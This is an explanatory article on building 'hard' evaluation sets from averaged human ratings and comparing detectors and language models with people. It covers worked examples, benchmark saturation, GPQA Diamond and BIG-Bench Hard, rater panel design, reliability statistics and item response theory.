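# Using averaged human ratings to define hard cases and to compare classifiers with people

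## What a "hard" case is and how researchers make one

In studies that compare people with computer programs, a hard case is an item that people tend to judge wrongly, such as an image, an audio clip, a text, or a question with a proposed answer. Researchers can't tell how hard an item is just by inspecting it, so they show it to a panel of people, average the answers, and count the item as hard if the average falls below a chosen threshold. Then they run a program on the hard items and compare its score with the people's. The averaging comes from psychological and educational testing, where examiners use it to remove bad questions. AI researchers use it to test programs that detect generated media, to build difficult exams for language models, and to study whether people can check an AI system's output.

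### Ten images

Suppose a researcher has ten images, five of them photographs and five made by an image generator. Each image is an item, and its known origin is its reference label, the answer that counts as correct. Five people, called raters, judge whether each image is "authentic" or "generated". The item average is the fraction of raters who were right about that image. The researcher also runs a classifier, a program that assigns items to categories. A classifier that separates generated from authentic content is called a detector.

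| Image | Reference label | Raters right (of 5) | Item average | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | authentic | 5 | 1.0 | right |
| B | authentic | 4 | 0.8 | right |
| C | authentic | 4 | 0.8 | wrong |
| D | authentic | 3 | 0.6 | right |
| E | authentic | 2 | 0.4 | right |
| F | generated | 5 | 1.0 | right |
| G | generated | 4 | 0.8 | right |
| H | generated | 2 | 0.4 | right |
| I | generated | 1 | 0.2 | wrong |
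| J | generated | 1 | 0.2 | right |

Over all ten images, the raters gave 31 right answers out of 50, or 62%. Guessing at random between the two answers would give 50% on average. The detector got eight of the ten images right, or 80%.

The researcher then picks a cut-off, the item average at or below which an image counts as hard. A natural choice is to count an image as hard when most raters got it wrong, which with five raters means an average of 0.4 or less. By this rule, images E, H, I and J are hard. On those four, the raters gave 6 right answers out of 20 (30%), while the detector got three of four (75%). On the other six, people and the detector both scored 83%. The researcher could report that the detector matches people on easy images and beats them by 45 points on hard ones.

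The arithmetic is correct, but that report would be unreliable. The cut-off capped the human score at 40%, while the detector's answers played no part in choosing the images. The raters' 30% is also partly bad luck, so they would tend to score higher if they judged the same images again (regression to the mean). Three of the four hard images are generated, so a program that always answered "generated" would also score 75%. If the researcher changed the cut-off to "at most one rater right", only I and J would remain, and the detector's score would drop to 50%. Four images are far too few for any of this to matter in practice, but real studies with thousands of items involve the same factors.

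### Why researchers want hard items

Images A and F show one reason. Every rater and the detector got them right, so they add the same amount to everybody's score and don't help distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one. A test made up of such items is no longer useful. This has happened repeatedly to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare language models. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors say they wrote a new exam because models had scored above 90% on popular benchmarks, which left little room to measure the best ones.

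Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when nobody can reliably tell the top models apart by their scores and those scores are near the highest observed. To measure this, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap (roughly, the difference that noise alone would produce) and call the result R. Their index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the noise. They count a value of 0.7 or more as high saturation, which means a gap smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 reached that level.

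The figure of 29 is less reliable than the ranking of benchmarks because it depends more on how standard errors are calculated. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so that very large tests do not dominate, and this makes the standard errors larger than the textbook ones. When they used the textbook formula instead, the ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band.

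The other reason researchers want hard items is to study oversight, in which people check an AI system's output for errors or fakes. They would like to know how well oversight works when the checkers lack knowledge that the system has. This is difficult to study directly, because if nobody can tell whether an answer is right, nobody can grade the checkers either. Hard items avoid this problem because participants cannot settle them unaided, but the researcher has the reference labels.

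Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) set out this design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, building on an earlier proposal called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers out of the model, and experts take part only at the end, when they mark the results. Bowman and colleagues expect everyone to be in a similar position to the non-experts when using more capable future models. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Confirmation bias*, recruiting 192 people online and giving them questions expected to be difficult for anyone without specialist knowledge.

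Bowman and colleagues made one of their two tasks hard by limiting time. Participants answered reading-comprehension questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes for a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The label "hard" covers both having too little time and lacking the knowledge or skill a task requires, and whether the two are similar is an open question.

### Two well-known hard sets

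GPQA Diamond and BIG-Bench Hard, which are among the most widely used tests of language models, both used human scores to decide what to include, but in quite different ways.

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of 448 questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, even with web access and more than half an hour per question on average. People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%. The Diamond subset keeps 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly. The *GPQA Diamond* results page from Vals AI, a company that tests models, gives the exact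 cut-off as at most one correct answer from three non-experts.

The condition on experts helps separate difficult questions from questions with a wrong answer key. Most non-experts may miss either kind, so a low item average cannot distinguish them. When two specialists independently arrive at the official answer, that is decent evidence that the key is right. The ten-image example did not need this check because the researcher knew where each image came from.

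BIG-Bench Hard is a subset of BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks from 450 contributors. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes the subset as 23 tasks, with 6,511 questions, on which no language model had outperformed the average human rater. The tasks include evaluating logical formulas, spotting sarcasm, and naming the shape that a piece of drawing code produces. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), the makers also dropped tasks that had more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores for comparison, or answers that a program could not mark by exact match or multiple choice.

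That rule doesn't require people to find the tasks difficult. It includes a task on which people average 95% and the best model 90%, but excludes one on which people average 30% and the best model 35%. The rule also applies to whole tasks, so an included task can contain many questions that everybody gets right. GPQA Diamond selects questions by people's errors, while BIG-Bench Hard selects tasks by comparing people with the models of 2022, so a good score on "hard" items means something different on each.

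The BIG-Bench Hard label also went out of date almost immediately. According to Zollicoffer and colleagues, the paper that introduced the set also showed that Codex, an OpenAI model, could beat the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks when prompted to write out its reasoning before answering. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) report in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that the best models scored above 90% by early 2025. They wrote a replacement for each task and kept making the new tasks harder until two reference models both scored below 70%, a rule that no longer uses the human average. Akhtar and colleagues still list BIG-Bench Hard as unsaturated, which is compatible with these high scores because their index depends much more on how far apart the top models are than on how high they score.

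GPQA Diamond took longer to saturate. Most of the non-experts who vetted its questions got them wrong. By May 2026, though, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated", and Vals AI no longer runs the Diamond set on new models. In Vals AI's final table, dated 1 September 2026, the top model has 95.45% and the fifth has 93.94%, a difference of three questions.

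### What to ask of a hard set

To understand a study of this kind, it helps to know who found the cases hard, what score measured the difficulty, what cutoff made a case count as hard, and which people were used to measure the difficulty again.

An item's average depends on both the item and the group of people tested. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that comparisons with a human "average" fail to separate the two, and that the group is often whoever was easy to recruit. For example, Bowman and colleagues gave five people the same set of exam questions. Four of them averaged 57% without help, and the fifth got 84%. The researchers reasonably excluded the fifth person because their design called for people who lacked the knowledge, but the questions were hard only for the other four.

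The gap between people and models can be wider still. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 21 language models on 667 questions from the United States medical licensing exam, each of which more than 300 medical students had answered. For 70.4% of the third that students found hardest, more than 90% of the models answered correctly. On mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, the figure was 32.2%. So a question that is hard for people may be easy for a model, and how often this happens varies a good deal with the subject.

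Most studies score an item by the share of people who got it right. Testing specialists often call this share the "difficulty index", although a higher value means an easier item. For this reason, *From Model to Classroom* (2025), which analyses students' answers to generated exam questions, reports one minus the share. By that measure, image J in the table has a difficulty of 0.8. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) computes the usual index with language models in place of people, and warns that the values for two test sets are not comparable because each set's values come from its own sample of models.

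Other researchers look at disagreement between raters rather than error. In a review of programs that mark pupils' short answers, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that low agreement between human markers did not reliably predict where language models would do badly. Researchers on generated images choose cases in other ways. *MIRROR* (2026), for example, tests detectors on a "human-imperceptible" subset drawn from psychophysical experiments, which are controlled tests of perception.

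The cutoff for a hard case can be less precise than it looks. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a study of how language models react to misleading hints, counts a question as hard for a given model if fewer than 25% of the other models answer it correctly. The study has only four models, so that share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. "Fewer than 25%" therefore means that all three other models were wrong, and a cutoff of 10% or 30% would select the same questions.

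Leaving out the model under test is sensible, because otherwise its own mistakes would affect which questions it is tested on. The equivalent for people is to use fresh raters, whose answers played no part in choosing the hard set. GPQA Diamond suggests how much difference this can make. It includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly, yet Romero and colleagues put the average score of domain experts on the same set at about 70%. A drop like this would be expected if the 70% comes from experts who did not check the questions.

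## Collecting the ratings

An item's average rating depends on who the raters are, how many judge each item, and what the researcher asks them to do. Changing any of these can move an item across the cut-off.

### Who judges

Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024), in *Organic or Diffused*, asked three groups of people to judge whether images were human art or AI-generated. Each person saw 20 images drawn at random from a pool of 670, mostly human artworks and the output of five image generators. The researchers paid 180 crowd workers, and the 177 who passed their checks were right 59% of the time, not far above guessing. More than 4,000 professional artists volunteered through social media, and the 3,803 who passed the checks scored 75%. Thirteen artists whom the team knew to be experienced at spotting generated images scored 83%.

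The groups also differed in which images they found hard. Crowd workers recognised 61% of the images from the generator DALL-E 3 as AI-generated, but only 51% of those from Adobe's Firefly. Professional artists recognised 68% of the DALL-E 3 images and 75% of the Firefly images. A hard set would therefore contain more Firefly images if it were built from the crowd workers' answers, and more DALL-E 3 images if it were built from the artists'. The thirteen experts wrongly called 21% of the human artworks AI-generated, often because they mistook an artist's slip, such as a window latch's slightly misplaced shadow, for a sign of AI. With a panel like this, clumsy but authentic paintings would look like hard cases.

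Each person judged only 20 of the 670 images, so each image received about five answers from crowd workers, about 114 from artists, and an average of about 0.4 from experts. The experts' 83% is a reasonable estimate of how good they are as a group, but they gave too few answers to calculate an average for each image.

The gap between groups of raters can be even wider for text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge 300 English non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by language models, in five batches of 60. Four of the freelancers did not use language models for writing. On the first batch, these four flagged 57% of the generated articles as generated, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing, though their average confidence was 4 out of 5. Five other freelancers,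 who often used language models for writing and editing, judged all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about one.

Not everyone who uses ChatGPT a lot can match that result. One of the five raters had stood out in a pilot study, and Russell and colleagues looked for more people like that. They tested ten candidates, all of whom edited generated text and used language models frequently, on five articles that at most two of the five pilot raters had judged correctly. Five candidates got at least four right, and four of those then scored 90% or more on the first batch. So six of the ten failed despite having the right background. The first batch is also weak evidence of how good the final panel was, because a high score on it was a condition of joining. The other 240 articles are better evidence, and the panel's vote was wrong on only one of them.

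Individual members were less reliable than the majority vote. One of them caught 59% of the generated articles overall and none in the last batch, for which the researchers had told the model which giveaways to avoid. The five members' scores average about 91%. Item averages from this panel would reflect that 91%, because an article that three of the five judge correctly has an average of 0.6 even though the majority vote is correct.

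Knowing the subject of a text is a different skill from knowing how language models write. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of generated academic texts and 64% of human ones. In another, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell mental-health advice written by AI from advice written by experts. General online experience doesn't seem to help either. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Chein and colleagues in which fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, predicted who could spot generated text, while smartphone and social media use did not.

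Which of these panels is best depends on the question. Crowd workers are a reasonable choice for studying what the public would fall for, but a poor one for studying whether trained moderators could catch it.

### How many people judge each item

If a proportion p of the people a researcher could recruit would judge an item correctly, the item's average over n independent raters will vary around p with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). This error is largest when p is 0.5, and halving it takes four times as many raters.

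In the ten-image example, two of the five raters were right about image E. The 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is about 12% to 77%, so nearly everybody could get image E wrong, or most people could get it right. We use the Wilson interval because it works better than "plus or minus two standard errors" when there are few raters. The table shows how the interval changes with more raters.

| Raters | Standard error at p = 0.5 | True rates that fit an average of 40% | Chance that an item with a true rate of 60% averages 40% or less |
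|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 12–77% | 32% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 22–61% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 31–50% | under 0.01% |

The last column gives the risk that an item most people can handle ends up in the hard set by chance. GPQA Diamond runs a similar risk because it includes a question only if at most one of three non-experts answers it correctly. A question that 60% of such non-experts could answer would still meet this condition 35% of the time.

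Whether this noise matters depends on how much the items really differ. Reliability is the share of the variance between item averages that comes from real differences in difficulty. It is also roughly the correlation to expect between the averages from two separate panels of the same size. The ten item averages in the example have a variance of 0.093. Sampling error accounts for about 0.038 of it, the mean of p(1−p)/4 over the ten images. The divisor is n − 1 instead of n because p is estimated from the same five answers. The remaining 59% comes from real differences, so the reliability is 0.59.

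The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes as the panel grows. If the current reliability is R and the researcher multiplies the number of raters by m, the new reliability is mR / (1 + (m − 1)R). With a reliability of 0.59 from 5 raters, increasing the panel to 20 (m = 4) would give 4 × 0.59 / (1 + 3 × 0.59) = 0.85. Increasing it to 100 would raise reliability only to 0.97.

Those figures are fairly high because the ten images differ so much. If the true rates in a set had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points around a mean of 60%, five raters would give a reliability of 0.34, twenty 0.67 and a hundred 0.91. A panel that was large enough in one study may be too small in another where the items are more alike.

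The formula also assumes that raters are interchangeable, which is sometimes false. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reports simulations of people annotating images, in which agreement rose steeply with the first few raters and levelled off after about six to eight. But when the raters formed two camps of similar size that followed different conventions, agreement dropped, even with more raters. Similarly, when an item's average is 50%, everybody may be guessing, or half the panel may be applying a rule that works on this item while the other half applies one that fails. Researchers can only tell these cases apart if they keep each person's answers as well as the averages.

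Even reliable averages can produce an unstable hard set, because items near the cut-off can easily cross it. The best evidence comes from language models. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt 1,023 mathematics problems many times each, and counted a problem as hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. They then repeated the procedure and measured the overlap between the two hard sets by dividing the number of problems in both by the number in at least one. The overlap was only 0.63 to 0.73 with 8 to 16 attempts per problem, 0.80 with 32, and 0.88 with 128. They projected that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem.

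Repeated attempts by one model are statistically much like single answers from many people, so a human hard set should have the same problem. It could well be worse, because each answer is noisier near a cut-off of 50% than near one of 10%, although much depends on how many items lie close to the cut-off. Hardly any study of people has 242 raters per item. With 20, a researcher can sort items roughly by difficulty, but should expect a fair number of the "hard" ones to change if someone repeats the study.

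### More items or more raters

Russell and colleagues spent about $865 per rater to have their 300 articles rated, so a panel of twenty would have cost over $17,000. A researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between rating more items and using more raters per item.

Several recent papers from overlapping teams at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology address this trade-off. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, say that most researchers use one to five raters per item, which is often too few. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten are too few for many common ways of comparing models.

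Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed results in *Forest vs Tree*. They simulated two models, one that answers the way people do and a worse one with noise mixed into its answers, and looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to distinguish them with a statistical test. The best split between more comments and more raters per comment depended on how they scored the models. On data about toxic comments, scoring by accuracy against the majority vote took 2,500 ratings and worked best with one rater per comment. When they compared the full spread of answers on each comment, 1,000 ratings were enough, with 120 raters per comment. They had not tested these recommendations by collecting new data, which they say was beyond their budget.

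Neither one rater per item nor 120 suits someone who wants to build a hard set. With one rater, every item average is 0 or 1, and the "hard" items are just the ones that a single person got wrong. If each item has 120 raters, 1,000 ratings cover only about eight comments. The simulations were about finding the better of two models, whereas a hard set needs enough items and a reliable average for each. A sensible compromise would be to start with a few raters on many items, then recruit more for the items near the cut-off.

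The same person usually judges many items. If a panel happens to include several suspicious people, they will lower the averages of all the authentic items together, and adding more items won't cancel this out. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, reran the simulations to account for this. In the toxic-comment data, the same raters had worked through comments in batches of 20. When the simulation accounted for those batches, the number of ratings needed to compare models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For some other measures, it only doubled.

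Rating items in batches is a particular problem for hard sets, because all the items in a batch will look harder if its raters were unusually weak. Assigning raters to items at random, as Ha and colleagues did, avoids this. Recording which rater gave each answer also helps, because it lets others check for the problem later.

### What raters see and answer

The wording of the question can affect how hard an item looks. "Is this news story real or fake?" could mean "did a person write it?" or "is it true?", and a machine's paraphrase of a true story is fake in the first sense but real in the second. If raters choose their own reading, the item's average mixes the two judgements, and the item may look hard only because people were answering different questions. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) separated the judgements by giving participants one slider from "machine" to "human"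 and another from "fake" to "legitimate".

Researchers can also show items, such as texts or speech clips, singly or in pairs. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed Czech speakers two short passages side by side, one human and one generated, and asked which was which. They cite earlier work in which people were more accurate with pairs than with single texts. So pairing tends to raise the averages, but each average then describes the pair, since a generated passage may be easy to pick out beside one human text and difficult beside another.

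Ha and colleagues used a five-point scale from "human art (very confident)" to "AI-generated (very confident)" and dropped the middle answer, "not sure", when they calculated accuracy. There is no fair way to mark "not sure" as right or wrong, but dropping it can change an item's average a lot. Suppose that 20 people judge an image and 10 are right, 2 are wrong and 8 are unsure. Dropping the unsure answers gives an average of 83%, while counting each as half right gives 70%. Dropping them also makes averages noisier for the images people are least sure about, because those images lose the most answers. The researchers also asked whether people had seen each image before and discarded the answer if they had. This is sensible, because someone who remembers where an image came from isn't detecting anything, and such answers would make well-known images look easy.

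Time limits lower item averages, most of all for items that take long to read or inspect. Some studies use this effect deliberately. QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, used raters under time pressure to find its hard questions, and other studies vary how long an image stays on the screen. Even without a limit, people differ in how much time they take. The crowd workers in the art study spent about eight minutes on the whole survey, or at most 24 seconds per image. The professional artists took longer, so some of their advantage may be due to patience. Russell and colleagues gave people a week for each batch of 60 articles, and their raters completed roughly 8 to 12 an hour.

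Giving raters feedback during the session raises the averages. Milička and colleagues randomly split 254 participants into a group that learned after each pair whether they had been right and a group that got their results only at the end. The group with immediate feedback became more accurate, and its members' confidence matched their performance better. In the other group, people made the most mistakes when they felt surest. With immediate feedback, the average therefore measures how well people do partway through a short training course, rather than unaided. Feedback also raises the averages more for items shown late in the session. To find out which items catch people unprepared, it's better to hold the results back until the end.

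Raters who click through without reading pull every average towards chance. If a share g of the raters guess on a two-way choice, an item with a true rate of p will average (1 − g)p + 0.5g. With one guesser in five, an item at 80% drops to 74% and one at 20% rises to 26%. This makes the items look more alike than they are, which lowers reliability, and some of the hardest may not meet a strict cut-off for hard cases.

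Attention checks are meant to catch these people. Milička and colleagues followed three of their pairs with a four-option question about the topic of the passages, so someone guessing would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all three right. Russell and colleagues required a paragraph of explanation for every article. This is much more expensive, but it checks attention on every item, and writing down reasons may well make people judge more carefully.

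Raters' beliefs about the mix of items also affect their ratings. In the study by Loth and colleagues, about 98% of the texts were machine-generated, and participants were not told this. Anyone who assumed a more even mix would call too many texts human, which lowers the averages of the generated texts and raises those of the few human ones. With so few human texts, only about 46 of the study's 2,318 judgements would be about human writing, which is a small basis for its conclusion that people cannot tell the two kinds of text apart. Telling raters the true proportion removes some of this bias, and showing them pairs with exactly one generated item does so automatically.

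Finally, people's judgements change as they rate more texts. Loth and colleagues report that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, when participants increasingly defaulted to "fake". The improvement is plausible, but the evidence for the decline is weak. Three quarters of the participants judged 22 texts or fewer, so the later results come from a minority who chose to keep going. The paper's totals are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people judging at least five texts each would have produced more than 5,000 judgements.

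If raters' judgements do drift during a session, a fixed order would build that drift into the item averages. Early items would look harder than they are because raters had not warmed up. Tired raters who call everything fake would make late authentic items look harder and late generated items look easier. Showing the items to each person in a different random order spreads these effects over the whole set. Short sessions also help, and the art study and the Czech study both stopped at 20 judgements per person.

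## Turning responses into a difficulty score

A panel's answers form a grid, with one row per rater and one column per item. To rank the items by difficulty, researchers reduce each column to a single number. Most use the share of raters who were right, but several other scores exist and can rank the same items differently.

### The scores in use

The share of correct responses is a simple score that readers can compare directly with chance level. However, it requires a reference label for every item and counts a lucky guess the same as a confident correct answer.

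Some researchers ask for a rating instead, such as how realistic an image looks from 1 to 4, and take the mean. This keeps more detail from each answer, but the mean still has to be converted into a difficulty score. A high realism rating means a generated image is hard to identify but an authentic one is easy, so researchers have to reverse the scale for one category before ranking the two together.

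Very different answers can also have the same mean. Suppose that eight people rate three images.

| Image | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| L | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 bit |
| M | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2 bits |

Everybody is unsure about image K, while image L splits the panel into two confident groups, perhaps because half of them noticed a flaw that the rest missed. Converting the ratings to right and wrong answers doesn't recover this difference. If 1 and 2 count as "generated" and 3 and 4 as "authentic", 50% of the answers are right for each of the three images.

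Entropy, a common measure of disagreement, is H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of raters who gave answer k. It is zero when all raters agree and highest when their answers are spread evenly over all the options. Entropy does not account for how far apart the answers are, so two images can have the same entropy even if the answers for one are much further apart. The standard deviation is therefore a better choice for an ordered scale. Entropy suits answers with no natural order, such as the names of animals.

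Entropy is also a poor measure of difficulty when there are only two answers. In the ten-image example, 80% of raters were right about image B and 20% about image J, yet both images have an entropy of 0.72 bits because four of the five raters agreed in each case. A researcher who picked the items with the highest entropy would get those that about half the raters answered correctly and leave out those that the most raters got wrong.

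Response time is more useful alongside the share correct than as a difficulty score on its own. People might be expected to spend longer on harder items, but a long response time may mean that somebody is looking carefully and about to get the answer right. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people judged images in sessions of 20. Their quick answers were close to chance, and accuracy rose steadily with viewing time. Combined with the share correct, response time can distinguish a fake that people accept at a glance from one they struggle over.

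The same study provides good evidence that the share of correct answers reflects real differences between items. People were right 54% of the time overall, but accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%. With about 39 answers per image, sampling error alone would be unlikely to produce such a wide range.

Finally, researchers can ask raters to predict how hard an item would be for other people. This takes little work because nobody has to attempt the item, but raters who know the answer may find it hard to imagine not knowing it. Language models are not very good at these predictions. Li and colleagues, who compared models with students on exam questions, also asked the models to estimate each question's difficulty for the students. The rank correlation between estimated and actual difficulty, which would be 1 if the two orders were identical, was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the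 older GPT-4.1. The models' estimates also clustered towards "easy". People might do better, but researchers would still need some actual attempts to check their predictions.

### Low scores on items that are not hard

If only 30% of raters judge an item correctly, the item may be hard or ambiguous, its reference label may be wrong, or the raters may favor one answer whatever they see. The item average alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

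Ambiguity can depend on how the researcher scores the answers. Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, had 1,000 crowd workers rate 134 phrases from film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. One of the harder phrases was "Still, it gets the job done - a sleepy afternoon rental", which has the reference label "negative". The researchers reduced the five answers to two, grouping "neutral" with "positive". Anyone who rated this lukewarm sentence neutral was therefore marked wrong, although neutral seems a reasonable reading.

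The best evidence on faulty questions and labels comes from tests for language models. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples from 15 older benchmarks that many people considered saturated. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand those that at least one model got wrong. In the 14 text benchmarks, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions (10%) as ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise faulty, and corrected the answers to another 26. One faulty question mentions ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second.

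These faults accounted for more than half of the models' apparent errors on most of the benchmarks. The true number is probably higher, because nobody inspected the questions on which every model agreed with the official answer. The paper's text gives the error rate for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as 5%, but its own counts are 27 of 300, or 9%.

A few faulty questions can cause most of the apparent errors, because good respondents rarely miss the sound ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are faulty. A model that gets 97% of the sound questions right will make about 29 real errors. If it disagrees with the official answer on 80% of the faulty questions, it will seem to make another 40. A hard set also concentrates faults, because a low cut-off removes most of the sound questions and keeps the faulty ones.

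Some of the remaining errors were the models' own, though. After the clean-up, most of the models still failed a question about somebody who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it" got full of ink, because they answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

Researchers can look for wrong labels in the pattern of answers. People who do well overall should get a sound item right more often than people who do badly, so the label is suspect if the strongest respondents get the item wrong and the weakest get it right. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used this idea to flag questions in nine benchmarks. One of their measures is the item-total correlation, the correlation between getting one question right and the total score, which should be positive. Experts found clear faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions. Correcting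 such faults can greatly change how models compare. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 went from third lowest to second place on GSM8K after a revision.

This check works only if total scores reflect skill. If all the raters are close to guessing, the highest-scoring ones are mostly lucky, and the researcher needs independent evidence for the label. That evidence is easy to get for images the researcher generated or photographed, but harder to get for "authentic" images from the web, because some of them may be edited or generated.

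When raters lean towards one answer, this affects a whole category of items. In the ten-image example, the raters answered "authentic" 30 times out of 50, although only half the images were authentic. They were right about 72% of the authentic images and 52% of the generated ones, which helps explain why three of the four hard images were generated. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar pattern. People were right about 69% of all images of everyday scenes but only 58% of the generated ones. For more specialised scenes, the figures were 60% and 40%.

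Signal detection theory separates raters' leaning toward one answer from their skill. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), training made analysts better at telling real images from generated ones but had little effect on how readily they answered "generated". The calculation requires answers to both real and generated images, so it can't be done with fakes alone, and it describes raters rather than single items. To reduce the effect of the leaning on item scores, each item can be ranked only against others with the same reference label, since the leaning should affect them all about equally.

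### Item response theory

An item's average rating depends on both the item and the panel that rated it. Item response theory is meant to separate the two. It assigns each rater an ability, θ, and each item one or more parameters, then estimates them all from the raters' answers to the items. Abilities are usually scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, gives the probability of a correct answer as

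P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty. A rater whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of being right, and a rater one unit above b has a 73% chance.

The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. As *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) points out, a hard item doesn't necessarily discriminate well. Strong and weak raters may fail it equally often.

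The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, for people who guess:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With four equally tempting options, c would be about 0.25. This floor changes the meaning of b, because a rater whose ability equals b now has a (1 + c)/2 chance of answering correctly, or 62.5% in this case. Lalor and colleagues used this model in their 2018 paper but described b as the ability at which a rater has a 50% chance, which is true only when c is zero.

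An item's average depends on who is on the panel. For example, suppose item X has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 1. Under the two-parameter formula, a rater of ability 0 has a chance of 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or 18%, of answering it correctly, while an expert of ability 2 has a chance of 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or 82%. The table compares X with item Y, which has a discrimination of 0.3 and a difficulty of 0.5.

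| Item | Rater of ability 0 | Expert of ability 2 | Average, one expert in ten | Average, half experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18% | 82% | 25% | 50% |
| Y | 46% | 61% | 48% | 54% |

With a cut-off of 40%, item X is hard for the panel with one expert in ten but not for the evenly mixed panel, although its difficulty parameter is the same for both. The mix of raters can also change which item is harder, because ordinary raters do worse on X and experts do worse on Y. This reversal can't happen in the one-parameter model, where all items have the same slope.

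If every rater judges every item, the one-parameter model ranks the items exactly as the share of correct responses does. The model is more useful when different people judge different items, because it can adjust for a weak group of raters. For this adjustment to work, the groups must have some raters or items in common, or the researcher must assign raters at random.

These models need a lot of data. According to *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2019), researchers usually fit them to the answers of hundreds or thousands of people, who each answer at most about 100 questions. Estimating discrimination also requires raters of widely varying ability, and estimating the floor requires some weak enough to guess. Most studies of generated media have far less data. In the art study by Ha and colleagues, for instance, crowd workers gave about five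 answers per image.

Even a large panel won't help if the answers don't reflect a consistent ability. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) fitted the two-parameter model to people's attempts to tell AI-generated music from human music. The average discrimination was 0.016 for randomly paired songs and 0.024 for similar pairs, and the guidelines cited in the paper class anything below 0.35 as very low. With a discrimination of 0.02, a very strong listener (ability 2) is only about two percentage points more likely to succeed than a very weak one (ability −2). The difficulty parameter also stops being useful. A song pair that 60% of average listeners judge correctly would have a difficulty of about −20, on a scale where nearly everyone is between −3 and 3. The paper sensibly dropped the model and used a different method.

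If the floor c is fixed at 0.5 for a two-way choice, the model cannot fit items that mislead people. It cannot predict an average below 50%, but real images can have averages as low as 26%. The researcher can leave the floor out or let it fall below chance.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, let the floor vary and also added a ceiling, d, the chance that an extremely able respondent gives the official answer:

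P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

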